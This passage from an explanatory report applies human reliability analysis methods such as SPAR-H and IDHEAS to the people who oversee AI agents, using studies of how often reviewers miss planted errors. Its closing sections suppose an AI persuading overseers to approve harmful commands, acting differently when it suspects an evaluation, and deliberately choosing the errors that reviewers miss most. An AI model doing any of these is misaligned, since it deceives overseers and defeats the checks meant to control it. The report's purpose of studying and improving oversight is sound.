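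Andreas Bye, who works at the same institute as Hildebrandt, suggests in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) that AI may bring no failure modes beyond those of earlier automation, because what matters is the human's role, not how the technology is built. If so, methods that start from the human can still be used. Two of Hildebrandt's three events support this view, since people have long followed faulty automation and ignored automation that was right. Fabricated statements are harder to fit, because they can come with an argument for believing them, while a faulty gauge gives only false information.

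Bye also raises the idea, which he calls wild, of giving operators a random mix of good and bad advice so that they have to stay alert. A plant could also use these deliberate errors to measure f directly, because it would have a record of which advice was bad. In a real control room, though, someone would have to stop the operator from acting on the bad advice.

### Factors for the machine as well

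Hildebrandt's scheme treats the AI's error rate as given. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, examine its causes. They consider fleets of driverless passenger vehicles that operate within set conditions, while people in a control room help when a vehicle meets something it cannot handle. They treat the operator and the driving system as one team and ask which PSFs for people have a counterpart in the machine.

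| Factor for the operator | Counterpart in the driving system |
|---|---|
| Attention | How the system allocates its computing resources |
| Alertness, fatigue and physical condition | Resource availability: working sensors, energy, memory and processing capacity |
| Experience and knowledge | System maturity: exposure to data, test results and the range of certified driving conditions |
| Bias | Flaws from training data, algorithms or sensors |
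| Perceived urgency and severity | Risk tolerance: the safety margins and confidence thresholds in the software |

Remote operators have some difficulties of their own. They see the road only through the vehicle's cameras and other sensors, the connection may lag, and they may have to switch between several vehicles. Correa-Jullian and colleagues assign no numbers to these factors and say validation remains a challenge because there is so little data on remote supervision.

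A single list of factors for the AI and the human overseeing it makes it easier to see when one condition affects both. Fog, for example, can confuse a driving system and also obscure the operator's view. Suppose that in clear weather the system is wrong in 1% of difficult situations and the operator misses 30% of those errors, while in fog the figures are 20% and 80%. If a tenth of the situations occur in fog, the average error rate is 2.9% and the average miss rate is 35%. Multiplying these averages gives an uncaught error in about 1.0% of situations, but calculating the rate for each kind of weather before averaging gives 1.9%. Code review could have the same problem if the changes that confuse the AI are also the hardest for a person to follow.

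### Using the error probability in real time

All of these proposals are for analysts who estimate risk in advance. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes calculating the HEP while the operator is working and using it to decide what an AI agent may do. The system is also for nuclear control rooms. One part matches written procedures to the buttons and screens the operator must use. Another simulates the operator's thinking to predict workload and the time each task will take. A third uses a language model to estimate the probability of a mental error from the factors in IDHEAS-ECA.

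The calculation combines two probabilities, as IDHEAS-ECA does. Pc is the chance of a mental error when there is enough time, and Pt is the chance that the task takes longer than the time available. In IDHEAS-ECA, the overall HEP is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). For Pt, Xiao and colleagues assume that the time required follows a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with a long tail of slow cases) with a spread of 0.28. If the median time required is 10 minutes, Pt is 0.50 when 10 minutes are available, about 0.07 when 15 are available, and below 0.01 when 20 are available.

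A "safety gate" then compares the combined risk with a threshold. If the risk is low, the agent may give the operator minor help finding the right screen. If it is high, the agent can only suggest actions and explain the risks, and the operator must approve an action before it goes ahead.

Xiao and colleagues tested parts of the system on a full-scale reactor simulator, with graduate students in place of licensed operators. They report three participants in one passage and six in another, but three people at 20 to 40 minutes each could not have produced the roughly three hours of data they report. The predicted task times closely matched the students' recorded cursor movements, and the predicted workload agreed with the students' questionnaires afterwards. They report no HEPs or threshold value, and they did not test whether the gate prevents errors. The results therefore support the predictions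 of time and workload, but not the safety mechanism built on them.

The gate's logic is also open to question. It requires human approval when the predicted HEP is high, which can mean that the operator is overloaded and badly placed to judge the agent's suggestion, and approval gives the operator another task. An approval step with f = 0.9 still stops one wrong action in ten, so it is better than letting the agent act alone. But a high HEP would be a better reason to bring in a second person, slow the process down or rule out certain actions.

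### Overseers of general-purpose agents

No one appears to have fully worked out a proposal of this kind for people who oversee general-purpose AI agents, such as a coding agent or an assistant that handles email and payments. The closest work concerns experts who use AI in safety assessments. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that automation bias in this work is a problem of human and organizational reliability rather than a failure of the AI model. Drawing on evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear power, Stein finds that even with highly accurate systems, experts do less independent checking, consider fewer hypotheses and become less likely to detect errors when the automation fails.

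The four-way tree could be adapted to a coding agent. Rejecting a sound change usually causes delay, not harm, so an analyst should count such rejections separately from approvals of harmful changes instead of adding the two together. An agent may also ask for approval hundreds of times a day, whereas a control-room analyst usually has a few well-defined decisions to model. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer approves 60% of the harmful ones, the chance that at least one gets through in 1,000 proposals is about 45%, assuming that each case is independent. Some harm also builds up over many steps that each look acceptable, so the analyst has no single approval to enter in the tree as the human failure.

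## How far can the numbers be trusted?

The calculations so far have taken SPAR-H's nominal HEPs and multipliers as given. The 2005 report did not explain clearly where these values came from. Boring and Blackman (2007) traced them in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*.

### Where the multipliers came from

The nominal HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis comes from a deliberately pessimistic screening table in THERP, where it applies to a control-room crew that has 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The curve that Swain and Guttmann used for detailed analysis gives 0.001 for the same 30 minutes, so the starting point could have been ten times lower. The time multipliers come from the same screening table. Barely adequate time has a multiplier of 10 because the table gives an HEP of 0.1 for a crew with 20 minutes.

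Other values are applied to conditions less like the ones they were estimated for. THERP has no factor for complexity, so SPAR-H's developers used the number of alarms that sound at once. Three alarms count as nominal, four as moderately complex and six as highly complex. The multiplier of 5 for high complexity is therefore an estimate for operators who face six alarms, even when an analyst applies it to a code change that is hard to follow.

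THERP also has no value for a missing or misleading interface, so the developers used its worst HEP for interface problems, 0.05, which applies to manual controls that work against people's strong expectations. They divided this by the nominal HEP for action to get the multiplier of 50, which they also used for diagnosis. An HEP of 0.50 for an overseer with misleading AI output is therefore based on an estimate for operating manual controls.

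Most of SPAR-H's reductions in error probability for good conditions come from expert judgment, including the multiplier of 0.5 for a good interface. So do its different multipliers for low experience in diagnosis and action. For extreme stress, SPAR-H's developers kept THERP's multiplier of 5 even for diagnosis, which gives an HEP of 0.05, whereas THERP uses a fixed HEP of 0.25. Swain and Guttmann had little data on extreme stress, partly because such experiments are ethically difficult.

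### Factors that overlap

Multiplying the factors treats them as independent. Boring and Blackman point out that, according to SPAR-H's own documentation, the factors may not be independent and their effects may not multiply.

*Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) estimates how much this could matter for stress and complexity. An earlier study of trouble reports from Korean nuclear plants had found a correlation of 0.588 between the two, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together. If complex tasks are usually also stressful, a fivefold increase in errors on complex tasks already includes some effect of stress. Takao and colleagues therefore split the increase between the two factors. If x is the multiplier for complexity, the multiplier for stress is 1 + 0.588 × (x − 1), and the product of the two must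 be 5. This gives 2.59 for complexity and 1.93 for stress.

The same method also lowers the multiplier for extreme stress from 5 to 2.59. For a highly complex diagnosis under extreme stress, SPAR-H multiplies the nominal HEP by 25, which gives 0.25. With the corrected values, the combined multiplier is 6.7 and the HEP is 0.07.

The correction assumes that the original multipliers came from a large body of data in which stress and complexity occurred together. But the complexity values came from a table about alarms and the stress values from a separate table, so the corrected multipliers are no better founded than the originals. Still, the study shows that overlap could change an estimate nearly fourfold. The Korean reports showed an even higher correlation, 0.651, between available time and stress, two conditions an overseer with a deadline is likely to face together.

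### Screening, comparison and better data

Boring and Blackman write that the approach "does not guarantee valid HEP estimates", but defend it as a useful way to categorize and quantify human contributions to risk. A rough number is often enough for screening. If a system would be acceptably safe even with an overseer who misses half of the AI's errors, the analyst does not need to know whether the true miss rate is 5% or 20%.

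Comparisons can also be correct even if the numbers are inaccurate. If every HEP is too low by the same factor, the safer of two designs still has the lower HEP. This reasoning fails when the designs differ in the factor whose multiplier is wrong. For example, a company might choose between giving reviewers extra time (a multiplier of 0.1) and giving them a better interface (0.5). Extra time gives the lower HEP under SPAR-H, but that ranking is based only on a THERP screening table and an expert's guess.

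Boring and Blackman also recommend checking HEPs against a plant's history, other analyses and the views of experts. Nuclear plants have decades of operating records to check against, but records of people supervising AI agents cover a few years at most.

The NRC has tried to base its error rates on better data. In a draft report, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra acknowledged that many older methods lack a strong basis in data. The resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions. They collected error data from nuclear power and other fields and sorted it into 27 tables. Three contain base error rates, 17 cover the effects of individual factors such as noise, fatigue and interface design, and one of the other seven covers the combined effects of several factors. IDHEAS-ECA uses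 most of this data. The NRC published the final version of the report, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) in July.

More data have not settled how far the numbers can be trusted. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, notes that error rates from simulators differ too much to ignore from those in other sources, such as maintenance records. The NRC also still lacked guidance on how to state the uncertainty of an HEP. In one training exercise that Chang describes, one of 14 crews failed to notice that a cooling pump had stopped. The crews had no procedure for checking this, so they had to notice it themselves. Chang suggests that the HEP for noticing a signal unprompted may be very different from the HEP when a procedure points to it. Such a difference would matter for AI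 oversight, because overseers often have no such procedure.

### Two simulator experiments

None of this shows how people perform with an AI. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues studied 47 chemical engineering students in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Each student handled three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, and about half had an AI that recommended actions. Those with the AI reacted faster, followed the operating instructions more accurately and reported a lower workload. The final state of the plant was about the same in both groups. The abstract reports better situational awareness with the AI, but the comparison of the two groups shows that it was lower.

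The experiment provides evidence about the interface factor and, less directly, about workload. It does not provide a human error probability (HEP) for oversight, because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and did not plant any wrong ones. The operators' lower awareness might make them worse at catching a bad suggestion, but the experiment did not test this.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a failure of automation. The 32 participants, half of them licensed seafarers and half regular video-game players, supervised a simulated autonomous ferry in a Norwegian canal. After 5 or 30 minutes of uneventful monitoring, two boats approached. The ferry stopped for the first boat, which left it in the path of the second, and the participant had 20 or 60 seconds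 to take over. Some participants supervised one ferry in light traffic and others supervised three in heavy traffic, and only some received a warning from the system.

With 60 seconds available, everyone took over in time. The table gives the results for 20 seconds.

| Ferries supervised | Warning | Took over too late |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 0% |
| One | No | 25% |
| Three | Yes | 25% |
| Three | No | 100% |

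These percentages are human error probabilities for taking over, and they are relevant to three performance shaping factors: available time, complexity and the interface. Boredom, which SPAR-H puts under fitness for duty, did not significantly affect how long participants took to take over, but it did affect how close the boats were when participants took over. Seafarers and gamers performed about equally well, but neither group had experience of supervising autonomous ferries, so this result is only weak evidence of how training for the job would affect performance.

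The sample is too small to use the HEPs directly. If each person took part once, about four people faced each combination of time, traffic and warning. Even if none of the four failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The jump from 25% to 100% may mean that heavy traffic and a missing warning are much worse together than either alone, but four people per combination are too few to establish that.

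### How often do people miss planted errors?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger trial. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

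This gives an HEP of 0.86, with a margin of about 2 percentage points. SPAR-H's nominal HEP for diagnosis is 0.01, and Swain and Guttmann's estimate for a routine check with a checklist is 0.10. To reach 0.86 with SPAR-H's adjustment formula, an analyst would need multipliers with a product of about 630. Someone who already knew the answer could find a combination that comes close, such as a misleading interface (50), degraded fitness (5) and moderate complexity (2), but probably few analysts would have chosen it in advance.

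The trial also provides evidence on fitness for duty. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this difference may reflect which testers reached the later prompts, because people who click quickly get through more of them. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

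Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't measure how often people miss a dangerous one. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do not approve everything out of habit.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists of varying experience read 50 mammograms with ratings they believed came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the rating was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

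When the AI's rating is wrong, the human error probability is about 0.80 for inexperienced readers and 0.55 for very experienced ones. Inexperience therefore multiplies the odds of an error by 3.4. SPAR-H's formula also multiplies odds, but its multipliers for diagnosis differ by a factor of 20 between low and high experience. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that experience protects less against wrong AI advice than SPAR-H assumes.

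Stein cites other clinical studies in which clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in only 6% to 11% of cases. These rates are not directly comparable with the radiologists' results, but the clinicians had reached their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them less likely to accept wrong advice.

How often people catch a coding agent's errors also depends on the kind of error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants Python tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. This result is relevant to the interface factor because a failed check is a cue on the screen. A study like this can produce a human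 error probability, but with 36 people the estimate is rough. If half of them missed a defect, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

Figures from real work can be harder to interpret. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. The remaining 74% to 88% can't be counted as the person's misses, because other agents caught many of those errors, so the figures don't give an HEP. The researchers also did not set out to vary any PSF.

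### Time pressure, effort and stakes

Several experiments varied a single condition but measured something other than missed errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, time pressure raised participants' reliance on AI advice from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. This supports treating available time as a PSF but does not provide an HEP, because relying more on good advice can reduce errors.

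The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labeling data. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. This result is relevant to workload and interface design, but it shows only the direction of the effect and doesn't provide a human error probability (HEP). An approval screen with one button for "yes" and a long form for "no" would probably have the same effect.

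A better display does not necessarily make oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The study does not provide an HEP, but it is a reason not to apply SPAR-H's credit for a good interface just because users like it.

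The evidence on stress is weaker. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) tended to defer more to wrong AI advice when more was at stake, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study provides neither a human error probability nor a basis for a stress multiplier.

### Is the overseer the right thing to measure?

One objection is that an error rate per person hides the organizational reasons why oversight fails. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They argue that overseers need to understand the system, see what it is doing, control it and have the chance to intervene in time. Companies often make users responsible for safety without the authority or resources to provide it, so users take the blame for failures others caused.

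Stein describes how operators of the Patriot air-defense system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003 after the system misclassified the aircraft. Three people died. A later analysis traced the operators' unwarranted trust to development, training and organizational culture as well as to the crews. Stein also cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag.

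SPAR-H partly accounts for organizational influences through its work-processes factor. But its multiplier for poor work processes in diagnosis is only 2, which seems small for an organization that has made its reviewers' approval a formality. A single management decision can also shorten review time, reduce training and discourage objections for every reviewer at once, and a per-person error rate does not show this shared effect.

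A reviewer's human error probability (HEP) does not measure the reliability of the whole safeguard if managers can overrule the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer notices and objects to 90% of harmful proposals, but managers overrule half of the objections. The review then stops only 45% of the harmful proposals, although the reviewer misses just 10%. Human reliability analysis (HRA) can still account for this if the analyst adds overruling to the risk model as a separate event.

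### An AI is not a passive hazard

Unlike a valve, an AI can argue with the person who inspects it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An overseer who asks an agent to justify a harmful command may get a convincing answer, and a trial that shows overseers only the command would then underestimate the miss rate.

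Trials can include the AI's influence on overseers by letting them question it as they would at work, but the results might not hold for a more persuasive successor. Even ordinary explanations do not reliably help people spot errors. In a clinical study that Stein cites, a biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

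An AI may also behave differently in a trial than in real use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If such a model makes fewer harmful proposals when it suspects a test, the trial will underestimate the model's error rate. This problem affects the overseer's miss rate less, because researchers choose which errors to plant.

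Researchers who test reviewers with planted errors may plant the wrong kinds. Suppose 5% of the planted errors are of a kind that reviewers miss 90% of the time, and reviewers miss 5% of the others. The average miss rate is about 9%, but an AI that deliberately chose the hardest kind would get 90% of its harmful proposals through. Researchers could reduce this risk by planting the most deceptive errors they can devise and reporting the miss rate for those separately.

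### How many planted errors are enough?

A usable estimate would come from trials that plant various kinds of error, under conditions like those of the actual job, and deliberately vary the main PSFs. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical studies of AI oversight have instead used artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways a flexible agent might fail, so even a good trial covers only the kinds of error its designers thought of.

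The number of planted errors a trial needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. If a reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all of n independent errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 0.01 and n = 299, this is just under 0.05. A trial with about 300 planted errors and no misses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. The same result would be needed to justify SPAR-H's nominal HEP of 0.01 as an upper limit for the job. If the reviewers miss one error, the trial needs 473 planted errors to support the same claim, and if they miss two, it needs 628.

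These figures apply to a single set of conditions. Testing SPAR-H's eight PSFs at only two levels each would require 256 combinations and, at 300 planted errors per combination, about 77,000 errors. Researchers could test far fewer combinations by assuming that the factors act independently, but that assumption is one of those in doubt. Testing the few combinations that reviewers meet most often, along with the worst plausible one, would be more practical. The trial should also involve many reviewers, because showing 300 errors to three people provides little evidence about anyone else.

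The rarity of harmful proposals is harder to reproduce in a trial. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful in real use, a trial with 300 harmful proposals at the same rate needs 300,000 proposals. Planting errors more often shortens the trial, but reviewers may become more alert, as factory inspectors did when defects were more common. In the mammogram study, 30% of the ratings after the first ten were wrong. Anthropic's design, with one planted command per tester, avoids much of this problem but needs a new person for every error.

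Showing that oversight is unreliable takes far less work than showing that it is reliable. If reviewers miss 15 of the first 30 planted errors, the true miss rate is very likely above 30%, and the organization knows it needs another safeguard.
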